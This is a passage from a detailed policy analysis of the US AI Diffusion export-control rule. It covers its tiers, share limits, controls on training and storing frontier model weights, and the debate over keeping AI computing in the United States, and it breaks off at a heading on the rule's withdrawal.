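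The uncertainty about American companies that built in Tier 2 with ordinary licenses came from an overlap between two parts of § 742.6(b)(10)(iii). Under subparagraph (A)(2), exports to any company headquartered in Tier 1 have a presumption of approval. The subparagraph does not mention the allocation or require the chips to stay in Tier 1. On that basis, Microsoft could have continued to get licenses for India after India's allocation was full.

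Subparagraph (B) applies the allocation to exports "to or within a destination" outside Tier 1, as well as to companies headquartered there. India is such a destination no matter who owns the chips, so on this reading Microsoft would have faced the same cap there as an Indian company. The heading's reference to "all other destinations" supports this reading. The preamble supports the first reading, because it describes the allocation as applying to end users headquartered outside Tier 1.

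The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on its website that if a company had no validated status, any computing power it received under a license "will count against the host country's TPP allocation." Neither BIS's statement nor the regulation's method of adding up the TPP licensed to each destination made an exception for American companies, so Microsoft's chips would almost certainly have counted.

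It is still unclear whether a full allocation would have stopped Microsoft's next order. BIS could have counted the company's chips toward Kenya's allocation and still presumed approval of its applications. In that case, an American company could have used up the allocation with 50,000 H100s and kept expanding, while BIS refused licenses to Kenyan companies, which could then only place small orders or apply for NVEU status.

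That outcome would also have undermined the share limits. It would have made little sense for BIS to limit the companies it had vetted most thoroughly and set no fixed limit for the rest. The stricter reading, under which the cap also applied to American license applicants, fits better with the rest of the rule. No company had to test that reading before BIS gave up enforcement.

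## Where frontier models could be trained and stored

The share limits and chip caps applied however a company used its chips. BIS wrote separate, stricter provisions for training the most advanced closed models and for those models' weights. A UVEU could keep a quarter of its computing power in Tier 2 countries, but it could not train one of these models there without permission.

### Which models BIS controlled

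BIS added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, its catalog of items that may need a license. The entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model, meaning any values the model learns in training, if training used at least 10^26 operations and the developer had not published the weights. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model to a task), but not collecting and preparing data.

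The chip caps alone would not have kept Tier 2 companies below the threshold of 10^26 operations for a controlled model. One country's allocation of 50,000 H100s could have performed that many operations in about 58 days, and the 320,000 H100s that an NVEU could have owned in 2027 would have taken about nine days. Both estimates use the rough assumption that an H100 achieves 40 percent of its rated speed.

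In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the number of operations used to train a model a reasonable proxy for its performance. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because developers already stored smaller models around the world, and foreign companies offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS controlled the weights because anyone who has them can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to develop weapons.

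Computing power is an imperfect proxy for a model's performance. BIS cited a consensus that more computing improves performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers also improve their architectures and training methods. Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS acknowledged that such improvements had let closed developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. It said it would consider better measures as they became available.

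BIS did not restrict open-weight models. It knew of none above the threshold in January 2025, and it judged that their benefits, for example to small companies and independent safety researchers, outweighed their risks for the time being.

### A threshold that could rise

Note 2 to the entry allowed the threshold to rise as open models improved. BIS would not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than were needed to match the capability of the best open model. BIS reasoned that people would not steal a closed model if they could download a better one for free.

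If matching the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would have been exempt from the control. If matching the open model took only 6 × 10^25, Note 2 would have changed nothing, because closed models trained with less than that were already exempt. The closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would have remained controlled even if it was weaker than the open one.

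The preamble gives a different result in that second case, because BIS described the exclusion there as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", whatever their training had required. BIS also did not explain whether the number "needed" meant the number the open-weight model's developer had used or the number the most efficient developer would use.

A company could classify its own model, relying on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. It could also ask BIS for a ruling. Models were to be compared using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but BIS did not name the benchmarks.

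Note 1 dealt with companies that trained an open model further and kept the result private. The new model stayed outside the control if the extra training used no more than a fixed number of operations or 25 percent of the Note 2 number, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives it as 2.5 × 10^25, which is a quarter of the basic threshold.

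### Training by validated companies

The main restriction on training, in paragraph 7 of Supplement No. 10, applied to every validated end user, universal or national, and to its parents and subsidiaries. Without authorization from BIS, none of them could train a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside Tier 1. They also could not rent computing power to a company headquartered outside Tier 1 to train such a model, even if the chips were in the United States.

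The second restriction would have affected American cloud companies at home. A UVEU could not have let a Singaporean developer train a controlled model in its Virginia data center without asking BIS. But paragraph 7 referred only to the location of the customer's headquarters, not its parent's. Read literally, it would have let a developer headquartered in California with a parent in Singapore rent the same chips.

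The rule still allowed fine-tuning a controlled model, as long as this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. It also allowed inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Validated companies could offer inference through a programming interface or rent out chips for it, and BIS committed not to prohibit this unless it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

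BIS did not say whether the 25 percent limit applied to all fine-tuning combined or to each round. A fine-tuned version of a controlled model is itself a controlled model, so a company might have measured the next 25 percent against that version. Four rounds of 25 percent would have brought the total to about 2.4 times the operations used to train the first model. The limit would then have restricted little, so BIS would probably have insisted on counting from the first model.

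Paragraph 7 restricted how an NVEU in Tier 2 could use its own chips in its own country. An Emirati NVEU could have used 320,000 H100s to serve customers or to train models below the threshold, but it would have needed permission to train a controlled model. The fine-tuning allowance would also have been of little use to it, because sending it the weights of someone else's controlled model required a license that BIS would presumptively deny.

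### Storing the weights

A company could store a controlled model in more places than it could train one. Under paragraph 8, a validated company could keep a controlled model's weights anywhere in Tier 1. It could also keep them in a Tier 2 country if a company headquartered in Tier 1 owned or operated the facility and the facility met the security conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. BIS explained that American developers might need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service.

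Even if BIS had let the Emirati NVEU train a controlled model in the UAE, the company's own data center would not have qualified to store the finished weights under paragraph 8, which, unlike paragraph 7, lacked the words "without authorization from BIS". Unless BIS waived the condition, the company would have had to move the weights to a Tier 1 country or to a facility that a Tier 1 company owned or ran.

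The three security paragraphs set the following conditions:

- **Paragraph 14** set the government-style standards for data centers. They treated model weights as information needing the highest level of protection against disclosure, alteration and loss of access. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and ways to detect tampering.
- **Paragraph 15** required the operator to keep controlled weights on devices that no other organization used. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, the operator had to set a maximum rate of output and enforce it.
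- **Paragraph 18** covered staff. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country could not have unescorted access to the data center. Those who had worked for companies from Tier 3 needed extra vetting.

Paragraph 15 also limited access if the permitted output rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months. In that case, the operator could provide access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte. Copying it in six months requires about 63 kilobytes per second, roughly the text of 16,000 short words. A busy commercial service would easily exceed that rate, so in practice its customers could have sent requests to the model without having general access to the machines holding it.

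Supplement No. 10 ended with an exemption for intentional publication of weights, data or code. A company could therefore avoid the storage conditions by publishing its model. It is less clear whether a plan to publish a model later would have allowed a company to train it in the Gulf. The weights would have been unpublished during training, and CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement has no provision for a model that its developer intends to release.

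### Rules for companies without validated status

BIS also put conditions on developers and cloud companies that never applied for validated status. It required a license to send controlled weights to any country, with a presumption of denial if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 1. In one passage of the preamble, BIS said it would presume denial of every application involving such weights, but in another it said it would presume approval for Tier 1 destinations. The regulation itself, as reproduced by AGORA, applies the presumption of denial only to recipients from outside Tier 1.

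The Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) exception removed the license requirement for most transfers of model weights within and between Tier 1 companies. The weights could be sent within Tier 1, or to a Tier 1 company's operations in Tier 2 if the storage facility met the requirements of the same three security paragraphs. Unlike paragraph 8, the exception did not require a Tier 1 company to own or run the facility, so an American developer without validated status could have stored its weights in a secure data center belonging to a Brazilian company.

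US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. For model weights, BIS exempted regular permanent employees of Tier 1 companies from this provision. Without the exemption, a lab in San Francisco might have needed a license to let an Indian researcher work on its model.

#### Renting out chips

Buyers using the AIA exception signed a certification that included a promise about renting out chips for training. The certification put the same kind of limit on a Norwegian cloud company as paragraph 7 put on a validated one. It also covered subsidiaries of foreign groups, which paragraph 7 did not mention. The seller had to send the certification to BIS once the buyer's chips reached a combined TPP of 253 million, about 16,000 H100s.

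Neither condition applied to a cloud company that bought its chips in the United States and had no validated status. For such cases, BIS added red flag 28 to the warning signs in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. It covered any provider helping to train a controlled model for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside Tier 1. The provider was to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to apply.

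Red flag 28 did not prohibit the training. A Singaporean group's American subsidiary could have rented chips in Virginia from this provider, trained a controlled model and kept the weights there. But if it had sent the weights to Singapore without a license, BIS could have accused the provider of aiding the violation.

#### Weights made abroad

The ordinary definition of an export would not have covered a model trained in Paris by a French company, because the model would not have been sent from the United States. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to such cases by treating a data center as a plant and its advanced chips as the plant's equipment. The rule therefore applied to controlled model weights produced with chips that were subject to US export controls.

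The French company could have trained the model without asking BIS, but US law would have governed where it could send the weights. It could have sent them to its own Swiss subsidiary under the AIA exception, provided the subsidiary stored them securely. It would have needed a license to send them to a Swiss bank, and BIS expected to refuse that license. Further training on older, uncontrolled chips would not have ended US jurisdiction over the model.

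### One training run in four locations

Suppose an American lab with UVEU status planned to train a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and open models had not raised the threshold to that level. At the speed assumed earlier, training would take about 88 days on 100,000 H100s. The table shows what the lab would have had to do in each location if it owned the chips.

| Location | Chips | Training | Weights |
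|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No export license | No permission needed | No export license while they stayed in the United States |
| Norway | AIA exception or UVEU status, with at most half the lab's computing power abroad | No permission needed | Free movement between Texas and Norway under the AIA exception |
| United Arab Emirates | UVEU status and a worldwide fleet of about 1.4 million H100s | BIS authorization under paragraph 7 | Storage allowed in a secure facility owned or run by a Tier 1 company |
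| Texas and the Emirates together | As above, with a smaller fleet needed if fewer chips were in the Emirates | BIS authorization, however small the Emirati part | Secure storage in the Emirates, plus the AIA exception for controlled weights passing between the sites |

Paragraph 7 set no standard or deadline for granting the authorization, so the lab could not have known in advance whether a plan to train the model in the Emirates would be approved. Yet it could have trained the model in Texas and copied the finished weights to Abu Dhabi the next day. This combination makes more sense as a way to keep the ability to produce new models in Tier 1, while letting American companies sell existing ones abroad, than as a way to prevent theft, since the complete model is the most valuable thing a thief could take.

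The order of the work also mattered in the split run. If the two sites trained the model together, the lab needed authorization even if only 1 percent of the work took place in the Emirates. But the lab could have finished a model in Texas with 2.4 × 10^26 operations and then, without authorization for the training, fine-tuned it in the Emirates with 6 × 10^25, exactly 25 percent of the original. The total would still have been 3 × 10^26 operations, a fifth of them in the Emirates.

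If a lab had rented its chips from an American cloud company, the cloud company would have been the validated end user, but the lab, strictly speaking, would have done the training. Paragraph 7 treated renting out chips as training when the customer was foreign, but had no equivalent wording for an American customer in the Emirates. BIS would probably have read the ban on training outside Tier 1 as covering such customers, since otherwise most leading developers could have avoided it by renting.

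A lab could also have tried to build in the Emirates under individual licenses, without validated status, because paragraph 7 would not have applied. The training run would have taken about 176 days with the country's whole allocation of 50,000 H100s. But BIS can attach conditions to individual licenses, and a ban on training controlled models would have been an obvious one.

### How reinforcement learning would have counted

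After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts the weights to favor successful attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

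Reinforcement learning counted toward the threshold of 10^26 operations because BIS included "any subsequent training". A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining, followed by 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, would have become a controlled model partway through the reinforcement learning.

Whether reinforcement learning counted as "fine-tuning" under paragraph 7 is less clear. If it did, a UVEU could have done it in the Emirates up to the 25 percent limit. Otherwise, it was part of training, and the company needed authorization for any amount. BIS gave fine-tuning as one example of later training and did not mention reinforcement learning. Treating reinforcement learning as fine-tuning is plausible when it is a short final stage, but less so the more operations a developer uses for it.

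Even on the broad reading, the allowance covered fine-tuning only of models that were already controlled, which produced an odd result near the threshold. A lab with a base model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could have added 3 × 10^25 in the Emirates, but a lab with a base model of 9 × 10^25 could not have added the same amount there, because the extra training would have made the model a controlled one trained partly outside Tier 1.

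The definitions also left unclear whether producing the attempts counted as training. A developer produces them by running the model much as it would to answer a customer, and paragraph 7 allowed inference abroad. A lab might have generated millions of attempts in the Emirates and adjusted the weights in Texas. It could have argued that the attempts were training data, whose collection BIS did not count as operations. BIS could have replied that producing them was part of training. The answer could have decided where a large part of the work took place and whether some models crossed the threshold.

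### The threshold and the models of 2026

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 with the rest of the rule in November 2026. About two weeks later, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to the company's chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) attributes it to co-founder Sam McCandlish, who added that some of these models had advanced the frontier.

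None of the models below the threshold would have been a controlled model. Paragraph 7 would not have stopped Anthropic or its cloud suppliers from training them in the Gulf, and Anthropic would not have needed a license under the weights control to send them to an Emirati company. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the count included reinforcement learning, so leaving it out does not explain the low figure.

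The control would probably still have covered some of the strongest models of 2026, while missing others nearly as strong. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and he used a guess of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies' models may have been above the threshold.

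McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for regulating large developers' models, a tenth of BIS's figure. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Any Tier 2 buyer could import 1,700 H100s each year as a small order, enough to perform 10^25 operations in under six months. If BIS had used the lower threshold for its export control, it would have had to monitor far more companies or reconsider the small-order exception, which it had designed for quantities too small to matter.

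It is uncertain how far open models would have raised the threshold by then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. BIS could have used an index like this to identify which closed models were no better than the best open one. To apply Note 2, it would still have had to convert that level of capability into a number of operations.

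As algorithms improve, a given level of capability takes fewer operations to reach. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut the number by a factor of about three. On those guesses, a developer would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations to match Fable 5.0 with the older methods and 10^26 with the newer ones. If someone had published an equally capable open model, the threshold would have risen to 3 × 10^26 if BIS assumed the older methods, but stayed at 10^26 if it assumed the newer ones. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt in the first case and controlled in the second.

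## Arguments for and against keeping AI computing at home

Officials and outside supporters gave four main reasons for the location provisions. First, thieves or hostile governments could take models and chips held abroad. Second, chips abroad could end up serving China. Third, controlling computing power gave the United States influence over countries that wanted it. Fourth, without limits, cheap electricity and subsidies could draw frontier training offshore. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries.

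These reasons do not all support the same provisions. The risk of smuggling, for instance, is a better argument for inspecting data centers than for keeping half of a company's chips in the United States.

### Theft and seizure abroad

BIS feared that model weights would be easier to steal abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the rule came out, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, said that stealing weights is much like stealing chips. He reasoned that a thief who has the finished model no longer needs the hardware that trained it.

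A hacker can copy a model's weights over a network whether the data center is in Ohio or Abu Dhabi. BIS partly accepted this when it let companies store finished models in secure Tier 2 facilities. The share limits were also a blunt defense, because they counted every AI chip a company owned. In *America Last?*, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck (2025) argued that a cloud company knows where its chips are and what they are being used for. He wrote that chips used to check a bank's transactions for money laundering pose no threat.

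Location matters more for seizure, because good network security cannot stop a government from sending soldiers into a building or pressuring the staff. A seized model would become outdated as its developer released better ones, but the chips would stay useful for longer.

The evidence since 2025 is more about the risk of attack than the risk of theft. During the US-Iranian war, Iran's military publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the region, including OpenAI's Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose to 19 times its previous level, reaching $5 million for $100 million of coverage.

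The war lends some support to the 7 percent limit, which would have capped how much of its computing power an American company could lose in any one Gulf state. However, BIS set no comparable limit for Tier 1 partners, so a US company could have put half its chips in Taiwan, which China claims. If BIS had mainly wanted to protect data centers from attack, Taiwan would have been an obvious place for a cap.

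### Diversion to China

There was plenty of evidence in January 2025 that chips were being diverted. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a SemiAnalysis article, that traders were re-exporting restricted Nvidia chips to China from countries that needed no license, and that Chinese clouds and marketplaces offered a meaningful number of H100s. On ChinaTalk, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, described reports of a data center whose operators let Nvidia inspect the installed chips, then packed everything up and shipped it out.

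Chinese companies could also use chips abroad without importing them. Harithas expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

Limits on location were a weak remedy for both problems. Smugglers have easier targets than Microsoft's own data centers, and BIS barely restricted small orders. Patel and colleagues thought that smugglers might already be buying in small quantities and would continue, perhaps through shell companies like those Huawei had used to get other technology. Anthropic, which supported the rule, called in April 2025 for reducing the maximum size of orders that needed no license.

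Renting was harder still to control by location, because moving a data center from Malaysia to Texas would not have changed who could rent it. ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle and Google, according to SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel. Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk that Chinese companies could log in to data centers remotely, and said the rule did not cover this. The rule did restrict rentals by companies from outside Tier 1, but only for training controlled models.

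Supporters replied that the rule would make enforcement easier. BIS had few inspectors and did not know where all the chips were, and Goodrich compared checking every data center to finding a needle in a haystack. According to Harithas, the rule was meant to leave fewer surplus chips in circulation and to send the rest through a few channels that BIS could audit. Heim saw an advantage in a lasting relationship with approved operators, who would have to check their own customers.

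This is a good argument for vetting operators, requiring inventories and capping sales to unvetted buyers, but not for making a vetted American company keep half its chips at home. BIS could have audited a data center in Norway about as easily as one in Virginia.

### Influence over other countries

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) described computing power as a "strategic leverage point" that the United States was using to shape how AI spread. On ChinaTalk, he compared the arrangement to the international banking system, in which users get access on demand but the country in control can cut them off.

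Harithas described how the rule would have created this dependence. A data center owner in Malaysia typically borrows heavily and needs customers quickly to repay the loans. An owner who had to wait for NVEU status would have owed interest on an empty building, and would probably have leased it to an American cloud company that already had universal status. Local customers would then have built their software on that company's services, and switching providers would have been expensive because they would have had to move data, rewrite programs and retrain staff.

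Hosting data centers can also give a foreign government influence over the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it can tax them, inspect them and demand local partners. They suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing power could do serious harm by threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters can. This is one of the better arguments for limiting where data centers are built. A foreign government cannot tax or switch off a data center in Ohio, while Washington can still cut off the foreign customers it serves. On the paper's reasoning, though, the 7 percent limit might have been too loose, because a country hosting 7 percent of every American cloud company's chips would already have had considerable bargaining power.

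The main objection is that dependence breeds resentment. Harithas thought the well-funded Tier 2 countries would comply in public while looking for a way out. He wrote that being told "you were never going to win anyway" is very different from being told "you are not allowed to try." He predicted a "Third Way", in which several countries would together develop AI chips good enough for industry if not for frontier training. They might use RISC-V, an open chip design that anyone can build on, although he conceded that most such efforts were at an early stage.

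Goodrich doubted that most of these countries needed their own large data centers. He said Thailand would get more from spending $5 billion on encouraging businesses to use AI than from spending it on a national AI system. The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, was less sure. He cited the theory that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had learned to train models efficiently because its parent, a hedge fund, had run its own servers for 15 years. A country that only rented computing power might never gain that kind of skill.

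### Offshoring and the shortage of power

The reason most specific to the 50 percent limit was the fear that the United States would lose data centers as it had lost chip factories. On ChinaTalk, Goodrich recalled that Taiwan, South Korea, China and Singapore had paid companies billions to build chip plants, and that the US share of world production fell from nearly 40 percent in 1990 to less than 20 percent. Washington then had to spend billions to regain some of it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had more than a trillion dollars and were courting AI companies. Goodrich saw the limits as a way to prevent a repeat.

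Harithas likewise expected companies to go wherever they found cheap power, few obstacles and generous incentives, whatever that meant for national security.

Critics answered that the United States did not have enough data center capacity. Patel said on the podcast that data centers were in short supply in the West, that there would be nowhere to install many chips, and that "you can't reshore everything." Some Tier 2 countries had spare power. A developer in Brazil planned a 4.75-gigawatt campus beside an idle 3-gigawatt substation, according to Harithas.

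Heim agreed that if a government tells companies to build at home, it must make building easier. At about the same time, the Biden administration issued an executive order to speed up permits and power supplies for data centers.

#### What a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues later quantified this dispute by modeling a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over 12 years, counting construction, chips, power, taxes and the time needed to start operating. They estimated that it would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life in the United States. The table shows how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

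| Setback for the US data center | Lost value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Doubling of the electricity price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Delay costs the most because a data center earns nothing until it opens. Cheap land and labor make little difference, since computing equipment accounts for about 80 percent of the upfront cost and is priced similarly everywhere. The model therefore gives less reason for the original fear that cheap power and subsidies would pull AI abroad, but it suggests that a country could attract data centers by building them quickly. The Emirates ranked first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, largely because large projects took about 22 months there, compared with 24 in the United States.

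The researchers acknowledge that their figures are rough because much of the relevant data is private. Their baseline also leaves out the war. If the war delayed Emirati projects by a year and raised other costs, the UAE would fall to sixth place, about 7.8 percent behind the United States.

The American grid has become a serious obstacle to keeping AI computing at home. Connecting a new power source took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s, and buyers of large transformers in North America now wait more than two years. Many companies have avoided the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas. OpenAI started up the first 147 megawatts of its campus in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. But GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, has sold out through 2028, and on-site power costs more and becomes harder to manage at gigawatt scale.

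#### What this means for the 50 percent limit

If the model's figures scale up, a quota that held back 1 gigawatt of computing for a year would cost about $5.5 billion. The 50 percent limit would rarely have held back any computing, because the largest American cloud companies as a group already had well over half their chips in the United States. They could also have placed computing in allied countries. In the model, another year's delay would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada were in Tier 1, so an American company could have placed up to half its computing power there.

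That alternative depended on the allies building quickly. Harithas had expected Australia, with about 3 gigawatts planned, to gain the most from projects driven out of Southeast Asia. In June 2026, Australia still had no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating. The power shortage was therefore a stronger objection to the Tier 2 limits, which would have kept companies out of some of the places that could build fastest.

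Events since May 2025 have not supported the fear of offshoring. The Commerce Department never enforced the quota, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the United States still dominated AI data center construction, despite its slow grid connections. This is an imperfect test because chips for the Gulf still needed licenses under the 2023 controls, and the largest campuses there will take years to finish. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took a middle position in July 2025. Its researcher Janet Egan said that the United States "can't rely solely on restrictions" and also needed partnerships abroad (CNAS 2025).

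### Whether other countries would turn to China

Companies that opposed the rule argued mainly that it would help China. Glueck wrote that large economies would not sit out the AI revolution and would buy from whoever would sell to them. Chinese chips were worse, but buyers could compensate by using more of them, and the extra demand would finance Chinese manufacturers. He pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had reportedly just built a strong model, R1, with weaker chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also warned in February 2025 that limits on Tier 2 countries would push them toward China. He wanted to keep the security standards and drop the caps.

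China had little to sell them at the time. Harithas cites a forecast that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. Nvidia's best chip was at least 5.6 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B. Heim checked a database of about 700 AI systems and found that only two of the 260 with hardware information had used Ascend chips. Goodrich knew of no data center outside China that ran on Chinese chips and had the computing power of even 10,000 Nvidia H100s.

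Software was another barrier, because most developers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform and would have had to rework their systems for Huawei's. A country that wanted to avoid the licensing process could more easily buy Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to stay below the American thresholds. Goodrich expected many buyers to choose it, particularly those that planned to run models rather than train them.

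Harithas made a stronger version of the objection, which did not depend on Chinese chips. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their models, and a company in Indonesia can run them on whatever hardware it has. BIS had also exempted published weights from its controls, which gave foreign developers a reason to prefer open models. China could therefore gain influence over the world's AI software without exporting chips.

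The gap in chip production has not closed since. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made between 1 and 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and expect it to make 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. They add that China has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make, so its own developers could have used any chip it exports. The analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that those developers are already short of computing power. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

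The supporters' argument about chips has held up better than their opponents' for the period the caps would have covered so far. But nobody has tested how Tier 2 countries would have behaved under the caps, because the caps never stopped them from buying American chips. Heim himself thought the most likely way for the policy to fail was for officials to assume that China's weakness would last. Goodrich warned that China could use H20s at home and send a few of its own chips to prominent foreign projects, to make it look as if the American rule had backfired.

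### Large clouds and small ones

Patel and colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google," meaning it served the companies it was supposed to restrain. The three companies had more room under the share limits because they had so much computing capacity. They also had lawyers, security staff and experience with US government standards.

Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas thought would probably exceed the limit of 7 percent of its worldwide computing power there. If computing power is roughly proportional to spending, Oracle would have needed to invest about $93 billion worldwide to stay within the limit.

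This gave Oracle a commercial reason to object, but Glueck also identified a real flaw in the design. A company could place more chips in India if it installed more in the United States, even if the American chips were for video games and did nothing to make the Indian ones safer. He compared this to letting a company export more oranges because it had used more apples at home. Any danger from having 50,000 chips in one country would also be the same whoever owned them.

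Supporters replied that larger companies tended to be more secure. On ChinaTalk, Goodrich asked whether a small cloud company in Nepal that could not meet the security conditions should be building an AI data center. Patel and colleagues themselves expected the largest neoclouds to be mostly unaffected, since they could expand in Tier 1 and get licenses for Tier 2. They thought the owners of data center buildings in Malaysia, India and Brazil had more to lose, because the tenants those owners had counted on might no longer be able to get chips.

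Another objection to the charge of regulatory capture is that the supposed winners did not support the rule. Schneider noted on the podcast that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had not backed it, even though it could have removed many of their competitors. Goodrich thought companies naturally resist new oversight. Heim wondered whether some were protesting so loudly because a new administration was about to take over and might scrap the rule. Nvidia, which called the rule misguided on the day of its release, had a simpler motive, since it sold chips to both large and small cloud providers and would lose sales if either bought less.

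Computing power has become highly concentrated even without the rule. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's total, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The share limits might have added to this concentration but would not have been its main cause.

### How BIS chose the percentages

Glueck complained that BIS seemed to have picked its numbers "from thin air." BIS did explain its caps for NVEUs, which it based on the size of the clusters used to train leading models. But officials did not explain in the press release or the White House fact sheet why they set the share limits at 50, 25 and 7 percent.

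On ChinaTalk, Heim gave the most plausible explanation of how the minimums were chosen. He said officials had surely looked at where the chips were, found more than half in the United States and more than three quarters in Tier 1, and set the minimums below those levels to preserve the existing pattern. Patel and colleagues found that all the major American cloud companies would be safely above both minimums for the next few years.

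On this view, the percentages were outer limits and did not need to be exact. A company far from the limit would hardly have noticed whether the domestic minimum was 45 or 55 percent. The same reasoning does not justify the 7 percent limit, the only one likely to have changed the plans of a company such as Oracle. BIS owed companies a better explanation of that limit because its exact value mattered.

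Glueck overstated the limit's effect, though. He divided 25 by 7 to argue that it shrank Tier 2 from 143 countries to about three and a half, leaving most of the world without American chips. That would be true only of a company that placed the full 7 percent of its computing power in each country it entered. A company could have placed 1 percent in each of 25 countries, and other companies could have served the rest.

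Harithas's complaint about the country list is stronger. He wrote that an earlier draft had put 20 partners in Tier 1, and that Switzerland and Poland were dropped from it within weeks. Israel ended up in the same tier as Yemen. Harithas inferred that BIS had applied a second, unofficial test of whether a partner's export controls closely matched those of the United States. That would explain some of the omissions, but companies and governments had to guess at the test.

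Glueck also objected that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not consulted the industry, and wanted the agency to withdraw the rule and publish a proposal for comment. BIS had delayed compliance until May so that companies could study the rule and respond. The rule's preamble cited a law requiring BIS rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely." BIS had received 67 comments by the end of the comment period.

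### The European single market

The country list divided the European Union, with ten members in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2, although goods normally move freely among them. Rhodium Group, a research firm, objected in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that the tiers would fracture this internal market. The European Commission said on the day of the rule's release that it was concerned about the restrictions on some members, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

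A German cloud company could have put any number of AI chips in a Frankfurt data center, but it would have needed universal status or a license to move a large number of them to Warsaw. A Polish company could not have used the Tier 1 exception even for a data center in Germany, because its headquarters were in Poland. Investors would have had a reason to prefer EU countries in Tier 1 over those outside it, which is the kind of distortion the single market is meant to prevent.

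The United States could have defended dividing the EU by arguing that member states enforce export controls separately and some do it better than others. Because goods move freely between them, a smuggler can bring chips in through one country and send them out through another. Poland could have sought a doubled allocation, and its universities and hospitals could have placed small orders, but none of this would have made up for the insult of being excluded. Harithas expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their exclusion "bitterly" after their strong support for American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

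The practical damage would probably have been smaller than the political damage, because Europe was building so little AI computing capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's high-performance AI computing power at less than 5 percent. In June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department dropped the rule, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for "AI Gigafactories", large computing clusters across the EU. A year later, construction had not begun on any of the clusters.

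## How the rule was withdrawn, May 2025 to November 2026

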